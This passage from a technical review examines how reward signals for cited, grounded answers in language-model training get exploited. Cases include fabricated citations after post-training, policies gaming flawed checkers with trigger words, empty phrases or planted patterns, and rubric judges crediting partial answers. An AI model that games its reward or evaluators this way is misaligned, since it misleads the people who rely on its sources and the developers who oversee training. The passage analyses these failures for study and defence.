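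| Checkpoints | Neutral prompt | Asked for citations | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, original twelve | 9.0% | 0.8% | −8.3 |
| Post-trained, original twelve | 34.2% | 73.7% | +39.5 |
| Base, all fifteen | 11.9% | 10.1% | −1.8 |
| Post-trained, all fifteen | 35.2% | 74.9% | +39.8 |

Asking for citations more than doubled the share of post-trained models' answers that contained an invented one. The request for citations produced 28 points more fabrication than the request for a long answer, so length alone doesn't explain the increase. Base models had low fabrication rates, but they often didn't cite when asked, so those rates don't show that their citations were more reliable. Across all four prompts, only 5.3% of answers from the base version of OLMo 2 contained any citation, compared with 76.3% from its final version. The base version of Qwen2.5-72B, one of the three models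 added later, did cite when asked, and its fabrication rate rose from 47.8% to 71.7%.

An answer with more citations also has more chances to include a fake one. When Naboulsi adjusted for the number of citations in the fifteen-checkpoint analysis, the odds ratio for the difference between post-trained and base models' responses to the request fell from 6.75 to 2.28. The adjustment can't cleanly separate citing more from inventing more, because the request itself raises the number of citations.

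The exact percentages are uncertain. In a sample of 150 citations that Naboulsi alone labelled by hand, the automatic process found 78% of the invented ones, and 78% of the citations it flagged as invented were. The databases had also wrongly confirmed some citations. Correcting this increased the measured difference between base and post-trained models from 33.5 to 47.8 points but didn't change its direction.

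### Possible but unproven

Naboulsi tested whether a careless evaluator would favour the post-trained answers by training a preference model on four surface features: the number of citations, their formatting, and how plausible their authors and venues looked. The model preferred answers from the final version of OLMo 2 to those from the base version in 86% of pairs. Among pairs with equal numbers of citations, the figure fell to 52%, and almost all of these were ties. The preference model was therefore rewarding the number of citations, and their scholarly appearance added almost nothing.

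Half of this preference model's training examples were answers from post-trained models in another family. If those were the preferred examples, the 86% measures how easily a citation count identifies a post-trained model, not what an evaluator would have chosen without that instruction. The votes in Search Arena are better evidence that real evaluators favour more citations, though those users were judging systems that could search the web.

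The study's main prediction about training failed. Naboulsi expected fabrication to rise most steeply for obscure sources, where a real answer exists but the model probably can't remember it. Fabrication on those questions rose from 4.8% in base models to 56.7% in final versions, but it rose similarly for well-known sources. The odds ratio for the additional rise at each stage for obscure sources was 1.09 with twelve checkpoints and 0.93 with fifteen, and neither differed significantly from 1, which means no additional rise. The first analysis had a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the expected size and the second had an 83% chance, so the second result is stronger evidence against the prediction.

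The timing of the increase also complicates a reward-hacking explanation. In the original twelve checkpoints, the odds of fabrication were about ten times the base model's after supervised fine-tuning and seventeen times after the later stages. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate example answers, not to optimize a reward, so much of the behaviour was in place before preference training, when the model had no reward to exploit.

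Naboulsi's answer to whether reward hacking causes invented citations is "possibly, but not proven". Models trained to follow instructions will try to supply sources when asked, and if they can't look sources up, they will invent some, even if no reward encouraged it. Distinguishing this from reward hacking would require training copies of the same model on different rewards, such as one that counts all references and one that counts only real ones.

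### Paying only for references that exist

A Stanford course project tried the second of those rewards. Goyal, in *Reducing Citation Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, trained Llama-3.1-8B with GRPO to answer medical questions from memory and list its references. A program searched for each reference in two scholarly databases, CrossRef and OpenAlex. The reward was

R = (real references − 2 × invented references) ÷ all references − 0.1 × share of sentences without a citation

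with R = −1 for an answer that cited nothing. Goyal tested the model on 40 questions from a separate dataset, with four answers to each. At the best checkpoint, after 750 training steps, the share of invented references had fallen from 85.5% to 76.7%. The average number of references per answer rose only slightly, from 7.2 to 7.7, and the total number of real ones rose by 71%. Further training gradually lost some of the gain.

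Goyal then looked for signs of gaming in six ways.

| Check | Before training | At the best checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Citations to the five most reused references | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| Duplicate references within an answer | About 10% | About 10% |
| Mismatches between citations in the text and the list | 0% | 0% |
| Sentences with four or more citations | 0 | 0 |
| Average references in answers with a positive reward | 2.5 | 7.5 |
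| Answers at the lowest reward, with every reference invented | 39% | 28% |

The absence of stuffing is unsurprising because the starting model never put four citations in a sentence, so training had no such sentences to reinforce. An extra reference also raises an averaged reward like this one only if it is more likely to be real than the answer's other references are on average. The obvious way to game this reward is to cite very little, which the fifth check tests for. Before training, answers with a positive reward had only a third as many references as the average answer, but afterwards they had almost as many. Goyal considers this one of the two most decisive checks, but only 1.9% of the 160 answers before training (about three) and 2.5% after it (four) had a positive reward.

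The policy could have raised its reward by citing nothing, a larger loophole than any it used. An answer with no references scores −1. If a share v of an answer's references are real, the main term of its reward is v − 2(1 − v), or 3v − 2, which is below −1 whenever fewer than a third of them are real. The average reward was −1.56 before training and −1.31 at its best, so citing nothing would have scored higher throughout. The model probably didn't learn to do this because it rarely wrote answers without references. Setting the score for citing nothing below −2.1, the lowest any other answer can receive, would close the loophole.

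The share of references that included a DOI, a permanent identifier for a publication, fell from 54% to 14%, which may have raised the score without improving the model's recall. If a DOI led to a different paper, the program rejected the reference, even if the title was real. Without a DOI, it searched for the title and authors, so the same reference could pass. Omitting a wrong DOI still helps the reader. Rechecking the untrained model's references with their DOIs removed would show how much of the gain came from omitting DOIs.

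The model also began to favour well-known sources. Mentions of the *New England Journal of Medicine* rose from 68 to 89 across the 160 answers. This helped on some questions, since landmark trials are often the right papers to cite. But when asked how cannabidiol affects liver enzymes, the trained model cited famous papers on the drug's use for anxiety, epilepsy and schizophrenia, whereas the untrained model had cited a study of liver enzymes. Goyal chose this example because its reward had fallen the most, so citing the famous papers didn't earn the model a higher reward here. One example can't show how often the model cited famous papers that didn't address the question, and neither can the six checks, because none of them compares a reference with the question.

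The experiment used one training run per setting and one small test set, so it is only preliminary evidence that rewarding a model for citing papers that exist reduces fabrication. Even the best checkpoint invented three quarters of its references, more than the 68.5% invented by Llama-3.1-70B, a larger model without this training. A search tool removes most of a model's need to remember references, and a program can then check each one against the search log, as Su and colleagues did. Neither method would reject the epilepsy papers if the model had retrieved them, because they are real. A checker would have to read them and compare them with the sentence about liver enzymes.

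## What checkers get wrong and what they never check

Even a checker that reads every cited source makes mistakes, and training can make those mistakes more common. Developers usually choose a checker by its accuracy on a fixed test set of human-labelled sentences. That accuracy applies only to similar sentences. During training, the model writes new sentences, and it writes more of whatever the checker accepts.

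### Why test accuracy can mislead

Suppose a checker always accepts sentences that follow a certain pattern, even though they are never supported, and judges 96% of all other sentences correctly. If 1% of the starting model's sentences follow the pattern, the checker's overall accuracy is 0.99 × 96%, or about 95%. If training raises that share to half, accuracy falls to 0.5 × 96%, or 48%, even though the checker hasn't changed.

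The problem wouldn't show up in the reward. The table assumes that sources support 80% of the other sentences and the checker is equally accurate on supported and unsupported sentences.

| | Pattern in 1% of sentences | Pattern in 50% of sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Checker's accuracy | 95% | 48% |
| Sentences the checker accepts (the reward) | 78% | 89% |
| Sentences that really have support | 79% | 40% |

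A test set can easily miss such a pattern. A random sample of 100 sentences from the starting model has a 37% chance of containing no examples of it. A sample of 1,000 would contain about ten, which would lower the measured accuracy by only one percentage point.

*Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation* (Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2022) demonstrates this kind of failure with Sudoku puzzles. A policy received the first part of a grid and wrote the rest, and its reward came from a classifier trained on a million grids labelled valid or invalid. The researchers deliberately labelled 500 invalid grids as valid. These 500 were the only grids in the data that ended in 7.

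The classifier was 99.3% accurate on its test set, but it accepted all 1,000 invalid grids ending in 7 that the team tried. After reinforcement learning, about 85% of the policy's grids ended in 7. The average reward was above 0.8, yet fewer than 15% of the grids were valid. A model that only imitated the grids labelled valid succeeded 74.7% of the time.

This can also happen without labelling errors. In another experiment, the reward came from a classifier that judged whether a summary was faithful to an article. The classifier was trained only on summaries of seven tokens or more, so it had not learned how to score shorter ones. After the policy was trained on this reward, more than 90% of its summaries were at most two tokens long.

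Pang and colleagues used small specialised models and planted the Sudoku flaw themselves. Their experiments show that a checker with high test accuracy can still ruin a policy, but not how often this happens in practice.

### Which errors a policy can exploit

A policy can learn despite many random errors in its rewards. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of faulty automatic rewards, mostly for mathematics and code. In one study, researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9% when all the rewards were correct. Random errors are equally likely whatever the policy writes, so they don't train it to favour one kind of answer.

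Checker errors that depend on the wording of the answer are more dangerous. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on arithmetic problems with an exact checker, then altered it to accept any answer containing a chosen word. With the normal checker, accuracy reached 85.6%. When the word was "Certainly", accuracy stalled at 64.3%. The models put the word at the start of mostly correct working, and once nearly every answer earned the reward, further training did little to improve accuracy. When the word was "python", accuracy collapsed to 0.6%, because the models learned to write imitation computer code followed by an arbitrary number.

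The damage depended on how often the starting model already produced the word and how much more reward the model earned when it used the word. The checker's initial error rate didn't predict these outcomes. A word that worked only half the time didn't cause this damage.

Models don't always learn to exploit a checker's systematic errors. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which incomplete software tests accepted some faulty programs, but the share of wrongly rewarded programs didn't grow over 800 training steps. They also summarise *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), in which researchers planted eight biases in a judge. Policies exploited six of them after 68 to 478 steps, but never the other two.

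The number of unsupported sentences a checker accepts matters less for a citation reward than whether those sentences share a feature that the policy can easily produce.

### Word overlap and empty phrases

One such feature is shared vocabulary. "Engineers found cracks in two steel supports after the Harwick bridge closed in March 2026" uses only words from passage A but reverses the order of events. A checker that relies on matching words may accept it, and would also favour copying.

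Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, tested six checkers for summaries: GPT-4o-mini as a judge and five specialised systems, including MiniCheck. They first trained a simple classifier to predict human verdicts from surface features such as word overlap. All six checkers did best on summaries where these features pointed to the right verdict, and worse where they pointed to the wrong one. This suggests the checkers use similar shortcuts, although the second group may also be harder for other reasons.

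The researchers then tried two phrases with no factual content: the fragment "the document discusses" and a sentence saying that the summary follows from the document. These phrases strongly affected four of the specialised checkers, including MiniCheck.

| What the checker scored | Average change in score, on a scale from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|
| The empty phrase in place of the summary | More than +0.2 |
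| The summary with the phrase added at the end | +0.1 to +0.15 |

The second increase is about as large as the gain from correcting a summary's factual errors. In one example, which the researchers picked because it was striking, adding the fragment raised MiniCheck's score for a claim that water has "structural memory" from 0.005 to 0.49.

How much a policy could gain depends on how the reward uses the score. With a threshold of 0.5, the water claim would still count as unsupported, and a typical increase would change the verdict only for sentences already close to the threshold. If the reward were based on the raw score, adding the phrase would increase the reward almost every time.

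MiniCheck also tended to give a lower score when a rewrite introduced a negative without changing the meaning, for example by replacing "mistakenly believed" with "did not realize". Errors like this discourage a policy from paraphrasing, even accurately.

The empty phrases barely affected GPT-4o-mini's scores, but the model sometimes relied on its own knowledge instead of the document. Ramprasad and Wallace gave it articles altered to contain false claims, along with one summary that repeated the false claim and one that was true but contradicted the article. It scored the unsupported summary higher in 3.1% of cases, compared with 0.2% when the articles were unaltered. A policy trained against such a judge can sometimes be rewarded for stating a common belief that its sources contradict.

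More recent tests show that language-model judges can also accept responses that contain no answer. Gupta and Joshi report how often four judges, which were supposed to compare each response with a reference answer, accepted responses that were only a symbol or a generic opening.

| Judge | Empty responses accepted, on average |
|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 80.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% |
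| o1 | 6.0% |

Policies do find these responses during training. In one run, 94% of outputs became the words "Thought Process:". In another experiment, five of ten runs on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly into empty outputs. The judges weren't comparing sentences with cited passages, so a citation checker's error rates may be quite different. But GPT-4o-mini's resistance to two particular phrases isn't good evidence that it would resist everything a policy might produce.

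Checkers also remain sensitive to wording. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment with a policy trained against a model that scores reasoning steps. When researchers rephrased the policy's answers, it lost 43% of its reward gain.

A judge that grades a whole answer at once may detect that it contains errors but not how many. *Can We Trust the Judges?* (Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues, 2026) introduced errors into correct answers in four stages, starting with changes as small as a wrong date. A method that split answers into claims tracked the growing number of errors better than judges that graded the whole answer. The test checked answers against a correct answer, not a source, but it supports the claim-by-claim approach that the summed and averaged rewards already use.

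### Weak and strong judges during training

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured a judge's errors as training progressed. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO to answer medical and scientific questions. Each question had a rubric, and the reward was the weighted share of its criteria that a judge considered met. The judge was GPT-4o-mini in some runs and the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B in others.

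A panel of three models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same answers with the same rubrics but had no influence on training. Any difference between the judge's score and the panel's therefore came from how they applied the rubric. Every 25 steps, the researchers identified the criteria the policy had just begun to get credit for and calculated the weighted share that all three panel models rejected.

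| | GPT-4o-mini as judge | GPT-OSS-120B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with panel majority before training, medical | 82.9% | 92.1% |
| Agreement with panel majority before training, science | 75.8% | 92.1% |
| New credits the panel rejected, medical | Rose from 39% to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| New credits the panel rejected, science | Rose from 63% to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |
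| HealthBench score before training | 21.4% | 21.4% |
| HealthBench score at its peak | 29.3% | 31.9% |
| HealthBench score at the last test | 27.7% | 31.6% |

The medical runs were scored on HealthBench, a separate set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. The policy trained with the weak judge improved at first and then lost some of its gain, while its training reward kept rising. The same happened in medical runs with policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters, so a more capable policy didn't solve the problem.

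The rising share of rejected credits doesn't by itself prove gaming. Once a policy stops improving, more of its new credits come from inconsistency in the judge's verdicts, and the rejected share would rise even if the policy had learned no tricks. But inconsistency should remove about as many credits as it adds, so it can't easily explain why the total reward kept rising when the panel's score didn't.

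The researchers collected 53,447 wrongly credited criteria and sorted them into three groups. The Harwick examples below show how a citation checker could make similar mistakes.

- **Partly met (36%).** The judge accepted an answer that met only some of a criterion's requirements. A citation checker might accept "The inspection found cracks in two steel supports and rust on the deck" because passage A mentions the cracks.
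- **Implied but not stated (35%).** The judge filled in something the answer left out. A citation checker might accept "The council will pay for the repairs" because passage B mentions the council and the cost.
- **Too loosely matched (29%).** The judge accepted something on the same topic or a related idea. A citation checker might accept "The ferry is the fastest way across" because passage C describes the ferry.

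The two judges made these mistakes in nearly the same proportions, but GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many. This helps explain why the stronger judge reduced gaming without ending it. The policy could still earn credit for incomplete or imprecise answers, but less often.

Some of the remaining disagreement may come from errors by the panel. On a separate set of answers graded by human experts, the panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3 on macro-F1, an accuracy measure that gives passes and fails equal weight. GPT-OSS-120B scored 80.2 for medicine and 80.1 for science, so the panel wasn't clearly better than the judge it was checking. GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 and 74.5. The researchers also ran each setting only once.

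They found a warning sign that doesn't require a panel. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, sampled answers, and measured how likely the policy was to write those answers without the rubric, relative to with it. In all four main runs, this measure peaked within 100 steps of when the panel's score did. The training reward was highest at or near the end of every run, so it couldn't be used to decide when to stop.

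### When the rubric is incomplete

A judge can apply a rubric correctly and still reward a worse answer. Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers from before and after the medical run with the stronger judge. The three panel models preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answer on 78.4% when they compared overall quality without it.

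| Rating without the rubric, from 1 to 7 | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Overall quality | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The rubrics mostly rewarded adding content. Criteria that required the answer to include something made up 90.2% of the weight, and those that required it to avoid errors or other faults made up 8.6%. After training, the policy met 42.5% of the inclusion criteria, up from 27.6%, and 49.6% of the avoidance criteria, down from 51.6%. The average answer grew from 2,086 characters to 5,778.

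The measured drop in quality depends partly on the judges' instructions for the second comparison, which were to score a long answer with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate one. On HealthBench questions, where the answers grew less, overall quality fell by only 0.24 points. The researchers also haven't shown that the imbalance in the rubrics caused the decline. To test that, they would need to train on rebalanced rubrics.

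An averaged support reward has the opposite gap, since it ignores omissions, and a more accurate checker wouldn't close that gap either.

### Whether the source suits the question

A support check also doesn't assess whether the cited source is reliable. Suppose the Harwick search had returned a leaflet from an anti-lorry campaign group stating that years of heavy lorry traffic had caused the cracks. Citing the leaflet would give the lorry sentence full support. The summed reward would rise from 0.8 to 1.6 and the averaged reward from 0.85 to 1.0, as if the policy had cited an engineer's report.

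In *Verified Misguidance*, Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) measured how often real systems choose unsuitable sources. They asked ten models with web search, from five companies, 11,200 questions from Stack Exchange forums and retrieved the cited pages. GPT-4o-mini then classified 761,495 citations, and the team counted three kinds of failure.

| Type of failure | Share of citations |
|---|---|
| The sentence doesn't reflect what the source says | 30.6% |
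| The type of source is unsuitable for the subject, such as a personal blog for a medical question | 27.1% |
| The source's purpose conflicts with the user's need, such as an advertisement for a factual question | 5.1% |

About 20% of all citations failed only because the source was unsuitable. A checker that compared sentences with sources would generally have accepted these citations. For most models, unsuitable sources were nearly twice as common in subjects such as medicine and finance, where poor information can do the most harm.

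The suitability ratings are fairly crude. They depend on the subject and the type of publication, so a careful blog post by a specialist doctor would count as unsuitable for a medical question. The team also couldn't retrieve the pages for more than a third of the citations, and many of the missing pages were on forums.

Seo and colleagues describe a trade-off between citing sources faithfully and choosing suitable ones. GPT-5 chose unsuitable sources in 8.0% of its citations and misrepresented the source in 42.3%, while the figures for Claude Haiku were 30.1% and 12.3%. However, models from the same company had similar results, so the pattern rests on little more than five independent cases. Among individual citations, the three types of failure were close to independent, since all three occurred together in 0.42% of citations, the rate predicted by multiplying their separate rates.

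A model can become more faithful to its sources without choosing better ones, even when the two goals don't conflict. Perplexity's reasoning model misrepresented 18.0% of its citations, compared with 34.1% for the company's other model, but their rates of unsuitable sources differed by less than two percentage points. A support reward targets only faithfulness, so there is little reason to expect it to improve the choice of source.

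It could even make that choice worse. A policy that runs its own searches might learn to prefer blunt, confident pages, because their claims are easier to restate with full support than those of careful, heavily qualified ones. The audit can't test this because it compared finished products without varying their training.

### Whether the answer used the source

A model can also write an answer from memory and then find a passage that matches it. To test for this, Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, gave Qwen2.5-7B five passages and asked it to end each sentence of its answer with one citation. They then copied four words from one of those sentences into a passage the model hadn't cited, left the cited passage unchanged, and asked the question again.

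In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. After the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited that summary instead. Citations moved to the altered passage for about one sentence in 7 on two sets of questions based on Wikipedia, one in 11 on a third such set, and one in 35 on a set based on other web pages.

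A moved citation doesn't prove that the model ignored its original source. The altered passage did contain the copied words, so the model may have been following the instruction to cite a passage containing its answer. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge this but haven't checked a sample by hand to see which explanation is more common.

The same test showed no clear improvement in three search agents, all trained from this model with rewards based mainly on correct final answers. One did slightly worse on one set of questions. The experiment could reliably detect only differences of about seven points or more, and none of the agents had trained with a citation reward.

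A support reward wouldn't directly address the problem. A careful checker would reject the cartoon as evidence, but it would give the original citation full credit whether the model found Ledger's name in the article or remembered it. Khan and Bhuyan suggest penalising a policy when its citations follow planted words, but they haven't trained a model this way.

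## Combining support with correctness and coverage

An answer can get a perfect support score while leaving out most of what the reader needs, so developers usually add a second score for correctness or coverage. To test how much each kind of reward contributes, Huang and colleagues used rejection sampling to train separate models for each dataset with all three rewards, only the two citation rewards, or only the correctness reward. One dataset, QAMPARI, has questions whose answers are lists of names or other entities.

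| Rewards used | ASQA correctness | ASQA citation recall | QAMPARI correctness | QAMPARI citation recall | ELI5 correctness | ELI5 citation recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 40.2 | 77.7 | 17.5 | 20.6 | 11.9 | 61.3 |
| Citation rewards only | 39.8 | 79.4 | 12.6 | 20.3 | 11.2 | 62.9 |
| Correctness reward only | 41.3 | 49.5 | 23.1 | 16.0 | 13.6 | 41.1 |

Without the correctness reward, citation recall rose by less than two points on ASQA and ELI5 and fell slightly on QAMPARI. Correctness fell on all three datasets, and on QAMPARI the model found more than a quarter fewer of the expected answers. Its lists were almost as long, but a smaller share of the entries were correct.

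Removing the citation rewards lowered citation recall on ASQA by 28 points and raised correctness by only one. The rewards reduced correctness more on QAMPARI, where the model trained only for correctness found 23.1% of the expected answers.

Correctness and citation support conflict most when the sources are poor. For ELI5, the five retrieved passages contained only 9.1% of the key claims, but the model trained only for correctness included 13.6% of them in its answers. At least about a third of its correct claims must therefore have come from its own memory. Such claims increase a correctness reward but reduce a citation reward, because no passage supports them.

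### How the rule changes the winner

How a program combines two scores can matter as much as the scores themselves. Suppose answer A makes only one safe statement, so it has a support score of 1.0 and a coverage score of 0.1. Answer B has a support score of 0.8 and a coverage score of 0.6.

| Rule | Answer A | Answer B | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 × support + 0.5 × coverage | 0.55 | 0.70 | B |
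| 0.9 × support + 0.1 × coverage | 0.91 | 0.78 | A |
| Support × coverage | 0.10 | 0.48 | B |
| Gate: coverage counts only if support is above 0.9 | 0.10 | 0 | A |

Under a weighted sum, A wins whenever support has more than five sevenths (about 71%) of the weight. Multiplying the scores makes each count in proportion to the other, so an answer with almost no content earns almost nothing. But a policy with zero coverage then gains nothing by improving its support, so a weak starting model can have little to learn from.

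The gate prefers A because B falls short of the threshold and loses all its credit. An answer with 0.91 support and 0.6 coverage would easily beat both, so a gate doesn't favour empty answers in principle. The difficulty is getting there. Suppose the gate requires support for every claim, each claim independently has probability p of support, and each adds the same amount of coverage. An answer with n claims then earns, on average, an amount proportional to

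n × pⁿ

When p is 95%, the best length is 19 or 20 claims. At 80% it is four or five, and at 50% one or two. A policy that is still unreliable early in training therefore does best by making very few claims, and once it stops writing long answers, training can't improve them.

In *From Refuse to Richness* (2026), models trained on a strict grounding reward began to write much shorter answers within a few steps. The proposed replacement is the sum of 0.5 × grounding, 0.4 × coverage of a question-specific rubric and 0.1 × relevance, so an answer with one unsupported sentence keeps most of its credit. If A and B were equally relevant, B would score 0.10 higher under this rule.

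Experiments with length penalties support the same conclusion. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) compared two ways of rewarding brevity when answer quality is a continuous score. Multiplying the quality score by the brevity score shortened answers without lowering their quality. Giving the brevity reward only above a quality threshold lowered quality and made answers too short, at several thresholds. The two methods are equivalent if quality can only be 0 or 1.

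### Rewarding detail and relevance

Coverage is hard to score when nobody has listed what a good answer should contain. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* uses the number of correct facts as a substitute, and adds a comparison with another answer to keep the facts relevant. Its reward is

R = F ÷ (T + 1) + λ × ln(1 + F) + μ × W

T is the number of claims in the answer, and F is the number of those claims that web search results confirm. W is 1 if a language-model judge prefers the answer to one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. The first term measures precision, the second detail, and the third general quality, including relevance. The claims don't need citations, but the precision term has the same weakness as an averaged support score.

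The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B with GRPO on different combinations of these terms. The results are averages over six sets of questions, and the last column compares the answers with those of the original model.

| Reward terms | Precision | Confirmed claims per answer | Unconfirmed claims per answer | Answers preferred to the original's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
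| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision, detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision, relevance (μ = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01, μ = 0.1) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1, μ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

The precision-only run produced more confirmed claims than the original model, although the paper warns that a precision reward makes answers shorter and less detailed. The "+ 1" in the formula may explain the increase. With it, a single confirmed claim scores only 0.5 while twenty score 0.95, so a very short answer can't score highly. The model did lose detail at an earlier stage, when the team had it imitate the most precise of ten sampled answers, which cut the number of confirmed claims from 23.5 to 17.5.

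Answers became less relevant in the precision-only run, and rewarding detail made this worse. In one early experiment, when asked who Leon Wildes is, a model replied that he is an immigration attorney and that details of his work were not readily available, then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

Adding the relevance term raised the preference rate above 50% and lowered precision by less than two points. The detail term, weighted by λ, is harder to balance. At λ = 0.1, doubling the number of confirmed claims adds about 0.07 to the reward, not much less than the 0.1 for beating the original model's answer, and the preference rate dropped below 50% again. The researchers set λ to zero for their main model, which removed the detail term from its reward.

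The team used different judge models for training and testing, so these gains probably don't come from quirks of a single judge, but no people checked the results. The reward also doesn't distinguish the facts a question calls for from other facts. *From Refuse to Richness* tested a reward with the same kinds of terms and found that rubric coverage stayed close to the starting model's.

### Credit for correct answers only with support

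When final answers are easy to mark, a developer might reward only correctness and not support. *MedAgent-R1* (Chen, Zhang and Cai, 2026) shows that this can make citations worse. The paper's agent searches medical guidelines, a drug database and research abstracts. It then writes an evidence summary with numbered citations and answers a multiple-choice or yes/no/maybe question.

The agent first imitated 38,000 examples that an entailment model had screened for citation support. GRPO training that rewarded only correct answers then raised accuracy by five points, but it also raised the share of claims with no citation or an unsupportive one from 16.5% to 31.8%. Chen and colleagues call this fabrication, although the figure includes true claims that the agent didn't cite.

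In one case, the agent correctly recommended metformin with empagliflozin for a patient with diabetes and heart disease. It justified the choice by claiming, without a citation, that drugs of empagliflozin's type cut major cardiovascular events by 38%. The trial found a 14% reduction in those events and a 38% reduction in cardiovascular deaths. The correct recommendation earned full reward despite the mistake.

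To prevent this, the team made credit for a correct answer depend on support:

R = C × G + 0.5 × S + 0.2 × V − 0.1 × B

C is 1 for a correct answer. V is the share of searches that returned relevant text, and B is the share of the search budget that the agent used. An entailment model scores each claim against each of its cited search results, and the highest of these is the claim's score. If every claim scores above 0.7, S is the average score and the gate, G, is 1. Otherwise, S is −0.5 and G is 0.

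Without the two search terms, a correct answer whose claims average 0.9 earns 1.45. A wrong answer with the same average earns 0.45, and a correct answer with one unsupported claim earns −0.25. The agent therefore earns more from a well-supported wrong answer than from a correct one with a single unsupported claim.

| Training | Accuracy | Claims without support | Overlap with physicians' claims (F1) |
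|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 69.6% | 16.5% | 65.1 |
| Correct answers only | 74.6% | 31.8% | 58.7 |
| Search terms added, but no S or gate | 74.8% | 28.5% | 61.3 |
| S added, but no gate | 75.0% | 12.8% | 74.2 |
| Full reward | 75.1% | 4.7% | 82.6 |

The support term alone removed more than half of the unsupported claims, and the gate then removed most of the rest, with no loss of accuracy. A 14-billion-parameter model showed almost the same pattern, with 15.2% of claims unsupported after imitation, 30.5% with rewards for correct answers only and 4.3% with the full reward. GPT-5.5 judged support in these tests, so the agent had not simply learned to satisfy the entailment model. Two physicians checked 300 cited claims and found a similar gap, with 29.9% unsupported for the agent trained only on correctness and 5.2% for the one trained on the full reward. The sample deliberately included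 extra claims that GPT-5.5 had rejected, so the gap is more reliable than the exact rates.

The last column suggests that the strict gate didn't teach the agent to write one safe claim and stop, because the summaries came closer to the physicians' lists of claims for each question. But an F1 score rises both when the agent adds a claim the physicians wanted and when it drops one they didn't, so it doesn't directly measure how much the summaries contained. Starting from screened examples probably helped, since the policy could already pass the gate fairly often. The summaries also didn't become vaguer by one rough measure, with 2.3 specific medical terms per sentence compared with 2.1 for the agent trained only on correctness. However, when the researchers doubled the weight on S, accuracy fell by a point and they saw hedging.

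In another test, the researchers replaced the search results with results for unrelated questions to see whether the agents used what they found. Accuracy fell by 16.6 points for the agent trained on the full reward, but by only 5.2 points for the agent trained on correctness, which was evidently answering mostly from memory. Relying on evidence therefore made the more faithful agent less accurate when the search results were wrong, with a score of 58.5% compared with 69.4% for the other agent.

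### Credit for evidence only with a correct answer

Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026) reverse the condition in *Chaining the Evidence*, rewarding a search agent for its evidence only if its final answer is correct. Their method, C-GRPO, uses synthetic questions that an agent can answer only by combining several facts, such as "In which year does the council plan to reopen the bridge that engineers closed because of cracks in two steel supports?"

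Before training, a language model splits each question into statements with blanks. Here they would be "Engineers closed [bridge] because of cracks in two steel supports" and "The council plans to reopen [bridge] in [year]". A judge gives credit for a statement if it passes three tests:

- The agent's response names everything needed to fill the blanks.
- The pages the response cites support the completed statement.
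- A chain of supported statements links it to the final answer.

The last test catches evidence that is accurate but irrelevant to the answer. Suppose the agent answers "2027" but names a different bridge that also had cracked supports. A page might support the first statement about that bridge, but no page would support the second. The agent then gets no credit for the statement about the cracks, because nothing connects them to the answer.

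The complete reward is

R = 0.7 × C + 0.3 × C × E

where C is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, and E is the share of statements that pass, divided by the highest share in the group. A wrong answer earns 0, a correct answer without evidence earns 0.7, and a correct answer with the group's best evidence earns 1.

The next table gives the average accuracy of a 4-billion-parameter agent on four sets of difficult search questions.

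| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Imitation only | 30.3% |
| Reward for correct answers only | 28.7% |
| C-GRPO, weight of 0.3 on evidence | 36.6% |
| C-GRPO, weight of 0.5 on evidence | 32.4% |
| Weight of 0.3, without the chain test | 31.9% |
| Weight of 0.3, evidence credit for wrong answers too | 27.1% |

Without the chain test, agents learned to find entities that fitted isolated statements but were unrelated to the answer. Rewarding evidence in wrong answers was worse than not rewarding evidence at all. Early in training, a group may contain few correct attempts, so a wrong attempt with good citations can score above the group's average, and GRPO then reinforces it.

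The evidence reward also improved support, though modestly. The team compared 30-billion-parameter agents on questions that all of them solved, with about ten statements per question. Rewarding only correct answers lowered the number of supported statements from 6.2 to 5.3, while C-GRPO raised it to 6.6. Rewarding only correctness had also weakened the medical agent's evidence, by much more. Even after C-GRPO, only 5.2 of the roughly ten statements were linked to the answer.

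The judge pools all the cited pages and doesn't check which sentence each citation belongs to, so a response can attach the right page to the wrong sentence without losing credit. At most 20 cited pages count, a limit meant to stop agents from citing everything they open.

### Shortcuts that a sum creates

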